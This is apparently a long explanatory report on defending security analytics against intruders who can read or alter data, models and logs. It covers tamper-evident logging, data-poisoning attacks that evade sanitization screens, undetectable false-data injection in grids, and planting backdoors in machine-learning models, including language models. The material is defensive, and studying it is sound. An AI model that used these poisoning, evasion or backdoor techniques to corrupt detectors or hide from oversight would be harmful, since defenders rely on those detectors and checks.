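*Read access* lets an adversary see stored data, detection rules, models and analysts' notes. These show what the defender knows, which sources that knowledge came from and what would set off an alarm. *Write access* lets the adversary delete evidence, relabel hostile records as harmless, raise a threshold or replace a model. A defender who has a good copy can undo such changes. After a read-only intrusion, the adversary still knows what it saw, so the defender has to change that information. The defender cannot change some of it, such as years of training data or an informant's identity.

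### What an intruder no longer has to guess

Many defences against probing work by keeping the adversary uncertain. An adversary who can read the configuration file can find the bank's limit without the ten test transfers that probing took, any of which might have drawn attention. Kegelmeyer warned in a 2023 talk that "vulnerabilities thrive on model knowledge", and read access can immediately turn a black-box adversary into a white-box one.

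Defences against poisoning often depend on the adversary supplying only a limited share of the data. Under Kloft and Laskov's bound, an adversary who supplies 5% of the new data can hardly move the detector's centre. An intruder who can edit stored records can raise that share at will, and at 90% the centre can move by up to nine times the detector's radius. An intruder who can edit the stored average that sets the centre can move it without any hostile data.

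| Defence | Adversary who can read | Adversary who can also write |
|---|---|---|
| Secret threshold | Knows it without probing | Can move it |
| Limits on queries | Can copy the model and test it elsewhere | Can exempt an account |
| Features held in reserve | Knows which ones to imitate | Can delete or falsify them |
| Random choice among detectors | Can look for an input that all of them accept | Can replace them |
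| Statistics that resist outliers | Still needs a large share of the data | Can alter as many stored records as necessary |
| Tests on trusted examples | Knows what the tests cover | Can change the examples or the results |

Statistics that resist outliers hold up best against a reader because they never depended on secrecy. None of these defences survives unrestricted write access.

A defender who tests the model regularly may still miss a careful change to it. Kegelmeyer's talk describes an experiment in which Irad Zehavi and Adi Shamir edited the weights of a face recognition model. The edited model identified new pictures of Morgan Freeman as Scarlett Johansson 91.5% of the time, yet its overall accuracy was 99.35%. A malware detector altered in a similar way to ignore one group's tools could also do well on a general test.

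### Intruders who looked for what defenders knew

In June 2015, the Russian security company Kaspersky disclosed that intruders had entered its own network using malware it named Duqu 2.0. It was fairly sure that a state was behind the attack. Kaspersky (2015) concluded from an initial audit that the intruders mainly wanted to spy on its technologies, research and internal processes. In a separate statement, it said they also wanted to learn about its current investigations, detection methods and ability to analyse malware, in order to stay hidden.

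eWeek's *Kaspersky Lab's Own Network Hit by Cyber-Attack* reports that the malware had been in the network for several months. An early version of a new tool for detecting advanced intrusions finally exposed it during a test. The company had not yet released the tool, so the intruders could not have bought a copy and tried their malware on it beforehand.

Kaspersky played down the loss, noting that customers could license at least some of the technologies, but a licence does not reveal which investigations the company has open. The company also reported that its source code and malware databases were intact, although the audit was still a few weeks from finished. Its account is good evidence of what interested the intruders, but it does not establish whether they later used what they learned to avoid detection.

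In late 2023, intruders guessed the password of an old test account at Microsoft and used its permissions to read a very small percentage of staff mailboxes, including those of senior leaders and of employees in security and legal roles. Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024, disclosed it a week later and attributed it to Midnight Blizzard, a group sponsored by the Russian state. Its investigation indicated that the group had first searched for information about itself (Microsoft, 2024).

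Analysts use email to discuss suspects, evidence and gaps in their knowledge, so an intruder who reads it may learn which operations the defender has connected and which it has missed. Microsoft did not disclose what the emails revealed about the group or whether the group changed its behaviour as a result.

Microsoft's first statement said there was no evidence of access to source code. About seven weeks later, in March, Microsoft (2024) reported that the group was using information from the stolen emails to enter, or try to enter, other systems, and that it had reached some source code repositories. Some emails contained passwords or other secrets that customers had shared with the company. The volume of some of the group's attacks, such as password guessing, was up to ten times higher in February than in January. Like Microsoft's first statement, Kaspersky's assurances came from an unfinished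 investigation.

### Insiders and suppliers

Insiders already have access that outsiders would have to steal. In December 2025, the US Department of Justice announced the arrest of twin brothers, Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, who had worked for a government contractor. Prosecutors alleged that on 18 February 2025 Muneeb deleted about 96 databases of government information, some containing sensitive investigative files. About a minute after deleting a Department of Homeland Security database, he allegedly asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs.

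Prosecutors also accused him of reading and copying data. According to CyberScoop, he allegedly took more than 1,800 files belonging to the agency that handles employment discrimination complaints, as well as tax records with personal information on at least 450 people. The website devtake reports that the contractor, Opexus, had fired both brothers that day, and that a jury convicted Sohaib in May 2026 of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, among other charges.

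The case shows how much harm people can do if they keep their access after their jobs end. It is weaker evidence of an attack on analytics, because the databases held case files and public records and the apparent aim was to destroy them. Asking how to clear logs also does not prove that anyone cleared them.

A company that sends its telemetry to an outside analytics provider has to trust the provider's staff and security as well as its own. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), joint guidance from cyber security agencies in several countries, mentions several high-profile data leaks in 2025 through compromised third-party services. It describes them only in general terms, so readers can't tell whether intruders reached detection rules or security logs.

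### A controlled test on hospital scans

None of these victims reported that an intruder had secretly changed the results of an analysis. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) tested what such a change could do. They first checked whether an outsider could get between a hospital's CT scanner and the system that stores its scans.

With a hospital's permission, researchers connected a small computer to the cable beside a scanner, which took 30 seconds. They then scanned a medical dummy and intercepted the images, which crossed the network unencrypted. Within ten minutes, the device also captured the passwords of more than 27 staff members. A supplier with over 2,000 installations told the researchers that its hospitals did not encrypt this internal traffic because doing so was not common practice.

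For the second part of the study, the team altered lung scans from a public research collection using a *generative adversarial network*, a pair of neural networks in which one produces images and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The software cut a small cube out of a scan, filled in its centre with or without signs of cancer to match the surrounding tissue, and put it back. Three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience then examined 80 scans without knowing that any had been altered. A cancer detection program that had won a major competition in 2017 also analysed them.

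| Scans | Wrong diagnoses by the three radiologists | Wrong diagnoses by the software |
|---|---|---|
| 10 unaltered, without cancer | 0 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| 10 unaltered, with cancer | 1 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| 30 with cancer added | 89 of 90 | 30 of 30 |
| 30 with cancer removed | 81 of 90 | 26 of 30 |

These figures come from the results for each patient. The paper's summary differs slightly. It gives the radiologists' error rate for removed cancers as 94%, rather than the 90% the counts give, and reports that the software failed on every altered scan. In both versions, the radiologists and the software were nearly always wrong on altered scans, though they made almost no mistakes on unaltered ones.

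The team then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with added cancer and 87% of those whose cancer the software had removed. These rates are imprecise because each group had only five patients. The radiologists also suspected some genuine scans and had little confidence in their answers, so Mirsky and colleagues doubted that they would report such suspicions in practice.

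The attack depended on a convincing forgery. When the team used a simpler program that pasted in a tumour from another patient's scan, one of the radiologists recognised all ten fakes but also rejected three of ten genuine scans.

The study shows that an attacker with write access can deceive both a program and the person who checks its results, because both rely on the same altered image. In the study, no altered scan of a real patient went through the hospital to a doctor. A doctor with earlier scans or other test results for the same patient might have noticed a contradiction.

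Mirsky and colleagues considered a digital signature the best way to detect this attack. The scanner would sign each scan with a secret key, and the radiologist's viewing software would check the signature before displaying the image. Any change to the scan after signing would make the check fail. The standard file format for medical scans already supported signatures, but the team had never seen a hospital system use them.

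### Dividing up permissions

The simplest protection is to prevent any single account from changing all of the evidence, the detector and the record of changes. In the company with the network detector, analysts could read records and close alerts but not edit either. Engineers could train a new model, but someone else would have to approve it. Log store administrators would have no control over the detector.

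An intruder who stole one password would then get only part of what they needed. NCSC-NZ recommends limiting software too, by giving each program only the permissions its task requires. An AI agent that summarises logs, for example, does not need permission to delete them.

Dividing permissions protects less against people who cooperate. According to ThreatCluster, one of the Akhter brothers asked the other for the password of someone who had filed a complaint, and the pair used it to enter that person's account. Dividing permissions also does little to stop an intruder who has stolen an analyst's account from reading whatever the analyst can see. Encrypting the database does not help in that case, because the system decrypts the data for any account with permission to view it.

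### Chaining records together

A log should be *append-only*, so that people can add records but not change old ones. An intruder with enough control over the storage can still alter old records, so the defender also needs a way to detect such changes.

A *cryptographic hash* turns data of any length into a short string. Changing one character of the data produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find other data with the same one. In a *hash chain*, the hash of each record also covers the hash before it:

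hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ)

A toy version with three records shows what this achieves. To get each hash, multiply the previous hash by seven, add the number of megabytes in the record and keep the last two digits. The chain starts from 1, so the first hash is 7 + 12 = 19. An intruder later changes the suspicious transfer at 2:10 a.m. from 40 megabytes to 4:

| Record | Original size | Original hash | Size after the change | Correct hash after the change |
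|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:05 a.m. | 12 MB | 19 | 12 MB | 19 |
| 2:10 a.m. | 40 MB | 73 | 4 MB | 37 |
| 2:15 a.m. | 9 MB | 20 | 9 MB | 68 |

If the intruder changes only the size, the second record no longer matches its stored hash of 73. If the intruder also replaces 73 with 37, the third record fails the check, because its hash should now be 68 but the log still has 20. The intruder therefore has to recalculate every hash from the altered record to the end.

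Someone with full control of the log can rewrite it so that its hashes will still look consistent. The defender can detect this by regularly sending the latest hash to a separate system that the log's administrators cannot change. That system still has the original final hash, 20, while the rewritten log ends in 68. The outside copy also reveals whether records have been deleted from the end of the log. Without it, an intruder could remove the third record and leave a valid chain of two.

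The toy hash is easy to defeat because many different sizes produce the same two digits. SHA-256, a widely used hash, has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, so searching for a match is infeasible.

He and Yu (2026), in *Agent-Native Telemetry*, built a log system designed to detect tampering with stored records. Each source of telemetry signs its records in batches and links every batch to the one before. A collector checks the batches and periodically sends a signed checkpoint to independent storage. In 500 trials, He and Yu altered stored records, removed some or cut off the end of the log, and the system detected every change. The trials included only kinds of tampering that the method covers, so the result mainly confirms that the software worked as designed. The protection added less than one byte per record.

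The system also numbers its records, which helps to distinguish a quiet period from missing data. He and Yu asked AI agents whether a healthy service had failed during a fault elsewhere. With conventional logs, the agents wrongly suspected the service 26.7% of the time. In all 60 queries, the new system correctly certified that it had recorded no such failure. In 30 further trials where the network lost records, the system always reported the data as incomplete.

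An intruder can still delete records that arrived after the latest checkpoint. The cost estimate by He and Yu assumes one checkpoint for every 1,024 records, so an intruder could delete up to 1,023 recent records unnoticed. More frequent checkpoints would reduce that number. The guarantee also does not cover a compromised source, a dishonest collector or a stolen signing key.

### Copies that survive the intruder

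Restoring a deleted record requires a copy, because a hash can only reveal the deletion. The copy should be stored elsewhere under different accounts, so that an intruder who controls the main system can't delete both. In the Opexus case, some agencies permanently lost all public-records requests from 14 to 18 February, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Record. One possible explanation is that the last usable copy was made on 14 February.

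Copies make it harder to limit who can read the data, because each one gives an intruder another place to look. They also make it harder to delete old or private data. The US National Security Agency (NSA) and its partner agencies recommend an append-only, signed database where feasible, but accept that an organisation may need to delete older material (NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025)). He and Yu propose signing a record of each authorised deletion, so that a later reader can tell the deletion from tampering.

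### Signed models and records of origin

A defender can protect a model much as they would protect a log. After training, an engineer hashes the model file and signs the hash. A second person tests that exact version and adds it to a register of approved models. Before the detector loads a model, software checks the signature and looks for the version in the register. If an intruder edited the weights after approval, as in the face recognition experiment, the check would fail even if the model's accuracy had hardly changed.

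NCSC-NZ points out that hashes and signatures don't detect changes made before a model is published, so a model that someone poisoned before uploading it to a public repository can have a valid signature. The agencies therefore also recommend testing models and asking suppliers for a list of components and training data sources. They prefer file formats that contain only weights, because some older formats can run hidden code when a user opens the file.

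NCSC-NZ warns that a test against trusted reference data is invalid if an adversary has corrupted the reference data too. The defender should therefore keep test examples under separate control, with their own signatures and outside copies.

Training data needs a longer record of changes than a finished model, because many people and programs may change it. The NSA's guidance recommends signing the original data and having each person sign their revisions. A lasting change to a record should be saved as a new entry, and the old entry should be kept. Before each training run, the software should verify the database's certificate. If the check fails, the defender should stop training and audit the whole database.

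A record of who labeled the data and which models were trained on it is useful even when it doesn't prevent an attack. Suppose a company discovers in June that an intruder used an analyst's account throughout March to label hostile records as harmless. If each label carries the account's signature, the company can find all the labels from that month and identify every model trained on them. Without this record, it might have to discard the whole dataset.

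In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) argues that organisations should know where their data came from, how it entered the system and how much confidence it deserves, rather than aim for perfect trust, which is not practical. A digital signature can help establish the data's origin and route into the system, but it can't settle how much confidence the data deserves, because a genuine source can be wrong or dishonest.

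### A faithful record can be false

A matching hash proves that a record has not changed since the system stored it, but not that the record was accurate to begin with. If a compromised sensor had reported the 2:10 a.m. transfer as 4 megabytes from the start, the hash chain would have preserved that false figure and every later check would have passed.

Signing data closer to its source leaves less opportunity to alter it before it is signed. A signature from the CT scanner would expose changes made on the hospital network, whereas one from the storage server could certify a scan that an intruder had altered on the way there. Even the scanner's signature would not help if malware controlled the scanner or if staff scanned the wrong patient.

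He and Yu acknowledge the same limit in their own system, which can certify only what its instruments observed and accepted. To find out whether the laptop really sent 40 megabytes, the company has to compare its log with a measurement the adversary did not control, such as the internet provider's count of the same traffic.

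## Detecting that the analytics are under attack

If a company's log records a transfer as 4 megabytes but its internet provider counted 40, at least one of the records is wrong. Defenders have no second record for most of their data, so they have to look for signs of manipulation in the data themselves. Statisticians treat this as a choice between the *null hypothesis*, that the data contain only the usual noise, mistakes and gradual change, and the alternative, that an adversary has altered some of the data. The defender calculates a number from the data and raises an alarm if that number would be very unlikely under the null hypothesis.

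Such a test needs four things:

- A model of ordinary data, so that the defender knows how much variation to expect without an attack.
- A difference that the attack has to leave. If manipulated data look exactly like ordinary data in everything the test measures, the test cannot work.
- Enough observations to tell this difference from chance.
- Some ground truth out of the adversary's reach, to check the model of ordinary data and the test itself.

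The number of observations depends on the size of the difference. Suppose outbound traffic averages 100 megabytes per machine a day, with a standard deviation σ of 40, and poisoning has raised the average by δ = 4. To notice this with 90% probability, while accepting a 1% chance of a false alarm, the defender needs about

n = (2.33 + 1.28)² (σ/δ)² = 13 × 100 = 1,300

independent readings, where 2.33 and 1.28 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to the 1% and the 90%. A shift of 2 megabytes would take four times as many. A company with 2,000 machines collects 2,000 readings a day, but they tend to rise and fall together, so they are worth fewer independent ones.

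Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019) point out in their survey, *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, that many published defences have no explicit null hypothesis, so a defender can't calculate in advance how often they will raise a false alarm. They also distinguish two situations. If the training data were clean at first and an adversary added to them later, the defender can check whether the additions make the model less accurate on clean examples. Detecting poisoning is much harder if it may have been there from the beginning and no time stamps or records of origin identify a clean part of the data.

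### Rare poison and many alarms

Poisoned records, like intrusions, may be so rare that false alarms far outnumber real ones. Suppose a training set has one million records, 100 of them poisoned, and a detector flags 99% of poisoned records and 1% of clean ones. It finds 99 of the poisoned records and raises 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real.

How much this matters depends on what the defender does with the flagged records. Deleting all 10,098 would remove about 1% of the data and leave one poisoned record, which could be acceptable. But deleting unusual records also removes genuine examples of rare events, which a detector may need most. Checking the flagged records by hand, at five minutes each, would take about 840 hours.

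The defender can't detect the attack from the total number of alarms either. A clean set of the same size would produce 10,000 alarms on average, and chance typically moves that total by about 100 in either direction. The attack adds only 98. If the adversary had poisoned 1,000 records, the excess would be 980, which is far too many to be chance, but the defender could recognize it only by knowing the screen's false positive rate very precisely. At a rate of 1.1% instead of 1%, a clean set would produce 11,000 alarms, about as many as the poisoned set.

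Applying a second screen with the same error rates to the flagged records would leave 98 real alarms and 100 false ones if the two screens made their mistakes independently. Screens that examine the same features rarely make independent mistakes, because both tend to flag the same unusual but legitimate records.

### Screening training data for outliers

*Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018) tested outlier screening against "optimal" poisoning attacks. In these attacks, the adversary knows the learning algorithm and all the training data, and calculates which added records would do the most damage to a linear classifier. The calculation doesn't require those records to look ordinary, and they turned out to be quite different from genuine ones. Removing outliers before training therefore prevented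 much of the damage, even when the defender had few records compared with the number of features.

Flipped labels were much harder to detect, because the records were real and only their labels were false. They did less damage than "optimal" poisoning when nobody screened the data but more when somebody did, so testing an attack against the learning algorithm alone can understate the damage it would do to the whole system.

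The "optimal" poisoning was also designed without regard to the screen, which a competent adversary would take into account. Later that year, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed attacks to evade such screens and tested them against five. One screen removed records far from the average of their class, another removed those far from that average in the direction that separates the two classes, and a third removed those far from their five nearest neighbours. The fourth removed records that a first model fitted badly, and the fifth removed those that did not follow the main patterns of variation in the data.

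These screens stopped all the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried, but not their own new attacks. With 3% poisoned data, the new attacks raised the error rate of a spam filter trained on the Enron messages from 3% to 24%, and that of a film review classifier from 12% to 29%.

The attacks exploited two opposite weaknesses. A handful of records can strongly affect the results of some screens. The nearest-neighbour screen, for instance, measures the distance to a record's fifth-closest neighbour, so if six poisoned records sit in the same place, each has five neighbours at distance zero and looks ordinary. Other screens use measures that a few records hardly change, such as the average of a class, which barely moves when 3% of the data are hostile. The adversary can therefore predict the screen's limit and calculate the most damaging records inside it. Koh and colleagues also showed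 that poisoned records need not fit the finished model badly, so a defender cannot rely on simply discarding the records that fit worst.

Their adversary was very well informed, knowing the clean training data, the training procedure and the examples the defender would use to test the model. The screens were also fully automatic, and a person might have noticed that some poisoned records did not resemble any real message. Still, the weakness is general. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) traces it to the assumption that poisoned records lie far from clean ones. Several families of screen share this assumption, including those that examine a neural network's internal activity.

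A defender can avoid this assumption by measuring how each record affects the model's accuracy, as Nelson's screening test for spam did. But Paudice and colleagues note that this requires retraining the model for every record, which is impractical for large datasets. Testing records in groups takes less computation, but the adversary must not be able to choose the groups. A bank could test all the fraud reports about one card account together, because an adversary can lie about a transaction but can't change the account it belongs to.

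### When the false labels are in the test as well

A defender who distrusts a detector will usually measure its accuracy. *Cross-validation* does this without a separate test set. It splits the labelled data into, say, ten parts, trains a model on nine and tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test. If an adversary has changed some of the labels, the test parts contain false labels too.

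At Sandia, Kegelmeyer simulated an attack by flipping labels at random in a set of 500 training records from product inspections, about half labelled "pass" and half "fail". The model was an *ensemble* of decision trees, which are trained on different random samples of the data and then vote. Accuracy on untouched test data didn't drop noticeably until nearly 200 labels were wrong, but cross-validated accuracy fell almost in proportion to the number of flips.

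The two figures differ because an isolated false label differs from the labels of similar records. The model learns from the majority and predicts the correct label, which cross-validation counts as a mistake. If a model classified every record correctly and 20% of the labels were false, its measured accuracy would be 80%. The defender might discard a good detector as a result, but the drop would at least be a sign that something was wrong with the data.

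The warning disappeared when the adversary changed the method slightly, sorting the records into clusters of similar ones and flipping every label in one cluster before moving on to the next. With 100 flipped labels, real accuracy fell to about 60%, but the cross-validation estimate was still about 90%. Because the false labels within a cluster agree, the model learns them and repeats them in the test, where they match the other false labels and count as correct. Kegelmeyer's summary of this work called cross-validation ["actually deceptive"] under such tampering.

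Ensembles gave only partial protection. They made the model so robust to random flips, and Kegelmeyer described them in 2014 as low-overhead protection against highly tailored attacks. But the ensemble did no better than the average single tree against the clustered flips. If most of the trees learn from the same false cluster, voting can't correct their errors.

A small trusted sample would have exposed the attack. Suppose the defender keeps 25 records whose labels the adversary could not change. A detector that is 90% accurate will make two or three mistakes on them, and one that is 60% accurate will make about ten. An alarm set at seven or more mistakes would go off for about 1% of good detectors and 93% of bad ones. Detecting an attack aimed at a single customer or malware family would take a far larger sample, because such an attack hardly changes overall accuracy.

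Kegelmeyer's project also tried to find and correct individual false labels. Its software combined several measures of how badly a record's label fits its surroundings, and corrected the label when the measures agreed it was false. The demonstration used data in which 15% of the labels were false.

Another of the project's detectors learned from examples of attacks. Kegelmeyer, Wendt and colleagues (2017), in *Counter Adversarial Graph Analytics*, studied software that sorts the members of a network into communities and ranks each community by how suspicious its members are. The adversary knew every detail of the software and added links to innocent members to land in a less suspicious community. The defenders had only one real network, too little to train a detector on, so they generated artificial networks with similar statistics, attacked those, and trained an ensemble to tell inserted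 links from original ones. They then removed the links it flagged in the real network and measured how far the adversary's community returned to its earlier ranking.

This approach needs a good simulation and a good guess at the attack. Miller and colleagues describe a detector of deceptive inputs that was also trained on known attacks. It did well against those attacks but poorly against an unfamiliar strategy.

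### Checking readings against a physical process

Defenders have a better model of ordinary data in power grids and factories, because the readings have to obey physical laws. At a junction in a power grid, the power flowing in has to equal the power flowing out. If lines A and B carry in 60 and 40 megawatts, the only outgoing line must carry 100, apart from small measurement errors and losses. If a meter's reading breaks this balance, either the meter is faulty or the reading has been falsified.

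Grid operators apply the same idea to thousands of readings at once. They describe the grid by a list of unknown quantities x, its *state*, and by a matrix H that gives the readings each state should produce. The actual readings are z = Hx + e, where e is measurement error. Software finds the state x̂ that fits the readings best and raises an alarm if the mismatch, called the *residual*, is too large:

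‖z − Hx̂‖ > τ

If the meter errors follow a normal distribution, the squared residual, suitably scaled, follows a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom (for m meters and n unknowns) when no readings are faulty or tampered with. The operator can therefore run a standard hypothesis test, choosing the threshold τ to give any desired rate of false alarms.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that the test is blind to a whole class of false readings. The junction is enough to see why:

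| Readings | Line A | Line B | Outgoing line | In balance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 60 | 40 | 100 | Yes |
| One false reading | 70 | 40 | 100 | No |
| Two false readings, A and outgoing | 70 | 40 | 110 | Yes |
| Two false readings, A and B | 70 | 30 | 100 | Yes |

In general, an adversary who wants to shift the estimated state by c adds a = Hc to the readings. The best-fitting state then moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

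‖z + Hc − H(x̂ + c)‖ = ‖z − Hx̂‖

which is exactly the old one. The false readings describe a grid that could exist, so the check has nothing to find, however large c is. Statistical methods for finding several faulty meters at once don't help, because they start from the same residual.

The adversary needs to control the right meters. Liu and colleagues proved that in a system with m meters and n unknown quantities, any m − n + 1 meters are enough. The junction has three meters and two unknown flows, so any two meters are enough. Attacks on large grids often need far fewer meters than this, because each meter depends on only a few nearby quantities. In a simulated grid with 300 junctions and 1,122 meters, an adversary who could choose which meters to falsify usually needed ten to shift one chosen quantity by a chosen amount. An adversary who controlled a random 30% of the meters could find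 some undetectable attack about 60% of the time in that grid, but only about 10% of the time in a grid with 118 junctions.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the adversary must also know H, which power companies usually keep secret, and must alter readings before they reach the estimation software. The simulations used a simplified linear model of power flow, and the exact cancellation depends on that simplification.

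One way to prevent undetectable attacks is to protect enough meters to determine the whole state by themselves, because any shift in the state would then change at least one protected reading. At the junction, this takes two meters. Protecting only the outgoing line's meter, for example, still allows the false readings in the table's last row.

Independent measurements help for a similar reason. Some readings are critical, meaning that the operator can't work out the grid's state without them, so no other reading can contradict them. Liu and colleagues describe earlier work that added *phasor measurement units*, a newer type of grid sensor, so that other data could confirm or contradict the critical readings. The added sensors were meant to catch faulty meters, and they catch an adversary only if the adversary can't falsify their readings too.

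### A secret signal against replay

Replayed readings also pass the consistency check, but the defender can detect them by adding small random changes to the control commands and seeing whether those changes affect the readings, a method called *watermarking*.

Suppose the control system opens or closes a valve very slightly each minute, choosing the direction at random. The flow readings should change accordingly. If an attacker replays yesterday's readings, they reflect yesterday's random changes and match today's only by chance. If each change had a clearly visible effect, the probability of matching 20 in a row would be one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. In practice, noise hides part of the effect, so the test needs more time or larger changes, which disturb the process more.

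A watermark, which is a set of random changes to the control commands, must stay secret from whoever supplies the readings. It could in principle have exposed Stuxnet's replay of recorded readings, but malware on the controllers might see the altered commands and calculate readings to match. The random changes and the check would therefore have to run on equipment the malware did not control.

In November 2025, Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2025), in *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems*, proposed a test that needs no secret signal and no description of the attack. Each reading z is the true state x plus a false amount v, which is zero if the reading is honest:

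z(t) = x(t) + v(t), with H₀: v(t) = 0 and H₁: v(t) ≠ 0

An untampered reading should be close to the value predicted from recent readings and the model of the system. So in the simulations, the software forecast each reading, recorded the forecast error, and raised an alarm when the latest error differed too much from the average of the last 20.

Das and colleagues prove that both kinds of error are rare, but only under certain assumptions:

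- The system is linear and the defender knows its equations.
- The noise rarely takes extreme values, and the defender knows an upper limit on its variance.
- The adversary falsifies readings but leaves the control equipment alone.
- For the guarantee against false alarms, the two readings before the one under test are honest.
- For the guarantee against missed attacks, the combined false data exceed a minimum size.

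The last assumption excludes the most careful adversaries. Das and colleagues say they did not investigate attackers who stay below the threshold and still do serious damage.

They tested the method on a simulated pendulum balanced on a moving cart. In three runs it flagged 82% to 86% of the false readings, with false positive rates of 1% to 2%. A rival test that used a watermark and added up evidence over time flagged 30% to 48%, with slightly more false alarms. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because the rival is designed to raise a first alarm as quickly as possible rather than to mark every false reading. All three runs also used the same kind of attack. A constant shift in the forecast errors would cancel out of the new test after 20 readings. A plant that tested one reading a second would also get 36 to 72 false alarms an hour, which would be a burden in practice.

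### Monitoring the data pipeline

The tests so far look at the values in the data, but a defender can also monitor how the data arrive. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* proposes this for applications built on language models. The software would record the source, author and age of every document the model retrieves, and compare hashes to find unauthorised changes. It would also check that each tool's output has the expected format, since an unexpected field or very long text may carry planted instructions. All of this would go into an audit log covering each stage from the user's request to the model's answer.

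The same work lists poisoned live data, including tampered telemetry, separately from ordinary drift in data and settings. Statistics alone often can't separate the two, but records of the pipeline can help. Suppose there are 99 honest shifts in average traffic for every hostile one of the same size. When a test detects such a shift, the chance that it is hostile is 1%. If staff have logged a reason for 98% of honest shifts, and hostile ones never match a logged reason, the chance that an unexplained shift is hostile rises to about one in three. This check can fail if an intruder can write to the log of approved changes, because they can add a reason for the hostile shift.

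### Attacks that resemble drift

The model of ordinary data is weakest where ordinary data change, as the gradual poisoning of the traffic detector showed. Comparisons over longer periods help, because a steady push adds up faster than random variation. Suppose honest traffic moves up or down by about 3% a week at random, and an adversary pushes it up by 1% a week:

| Time since the start | Typical honest change | Change due to the adversary |
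|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 3% | 1% |
| 20 weeks | 13% | 22% |
| 1 year | 22% | 68% |

The steady rise caused by the attack is invisible after one week, suspicious after 20 weeks and hard to miss after a year, but by then the adversary may have finished. Legitimate changes can also be steady, as when a company grows, and a defender who allows for such trends makes the attack harder to detect.

False labels raise the same question on a smaller scale, because tired or careless staff also mislabel data. In 2014, Kegelmeyer's project was working on a statistical test to tell random label errors from deliberate ones. The Sandia experiments suggest that such a test could check for clustering, since clustered label flips did far more harm than random ones and carelessness would be unlikely to produce them.

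### Opponents who know the test

Koh and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both began their attacks knowing the defender's test. Miller and colleagues found quite a few other cases in which attackers defeated a defence by designing an attack specifically for it. Monitoring queries has the same problem, because a patient prober can evade it by spacing the queries out.

Miller and colleagues argue, however, that an attacker may well learn which classifier a defender uses but is less likely to know every detail of a separate detector that guards it. This is plausible for an outsider, but much less so for an insider or an intruder who has read the configuration files.

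A test can still be useful when the adversary knows it, because it limits the adversary to attacks that pass. This benefit varies greatly. Robust statistics such as ANTIDOTE's left a poisoner able to do little, whereas the five screens that Koh and colleagues tested still let errors on spam rise eightfold. Defenders should therefore test a screen against attacks designed to evade it before they rely on it, because testing it only against careless attacks may give them false confidence.

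### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A better test or more data will not always expose an attack, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to sell approvals on the side, so it plants a backdoor and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the loan amount.

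As with other backdoors, ordinary tests would almost certainly miss it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved two kinds of result about what else the bank could do.

The broader result applies to any model, but assumes that the bank can only send applications and see the answers. The company adds a hidden check for a digital signature made with its secret key. Without a valid signature, the model answers exactly as it would have without the backdoor. To find even one application on which the two versions differ, the bank would have to forge a signature, which nobody knows how to do in a reasonable time.

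The other result is narrower but more alarming, because it holds even when the bank can examine everything, including the model's weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. For certain models that begin with randomly chosen features, the company can follow the prescribed training procedure and tamper only with those random numbers. The tampered numbers look random to any efficient test, so the finished model looks clean. Goldwasser and colleagues gave a similar construction for simple neural networks with one hidden layer.

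Both results rely on the standard cryptographic assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve efficiently. If one of those problems turned out to be easy, the backdoors that rely on it could become detectable. Few security experts would count on that, since much everyday encryption relies on similar assumptions.

The proof applies only if the adversary trains the model or alters it afterwards, so it doesn't cover an outsider who can only add records to the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors planted by poisoning would probably be detectable. The result for a bank that can examine everything covers only the simple models described, and doesn't show that someone could hide a backdoor equally well in a large language model. The bank could still notice a bad loan when the borrower fails to repay, although one bad loan would not reveal a backdoor.

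Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considered an adversary who plants a backdoor only through the labels of training examples. For this to work, the training procedure must learn from those examples the rule that decides which inputs set off the backdoor. A defender with an equally large, representative set of labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn the same rule. The adversary therefore cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

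Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule depended on one number in a list of 16, the adversary's models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule mixed all 16 numbers in a way that is hard to learn, both sides did no better than guessing. The two sides also had nearly equal results on three types of backdoor from earlier research, based on sentence structure, writing style and word choice.

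This helps defenders reconstruct a backdoor, but not discover that one exists. The defender needs full access to the model and examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, which may be hard to get before an attack. Kaneko also tried to obtain them by running a search on the suspect model itself. With somewhat more data, this worked well when the trigger combined up to eight strings of text, but it mostly failed at ten. The search was also told which malicious output to look for, which a defender inspecting an unfamiliar model would not usually know.

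A defender who can't find a backdoor may still be able to disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the bank could supply the random numbers for training and demand a proof that the company followed the agreed procedure. Such proofs require far more computing than the training itself, and they don't help if the bank also relies on the company to choose the procedure. The signature-based backdoor can survive a little further training of the model. The bank could instead add random noise to each application before the model scores it, which would destroy the company's small, precise changes. But the bank would have to know roughly how large those changes are to choose the right amount of noise, and a company that expected the noise could make them larger.

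## Estimating the size of an attack and what can still be trusted

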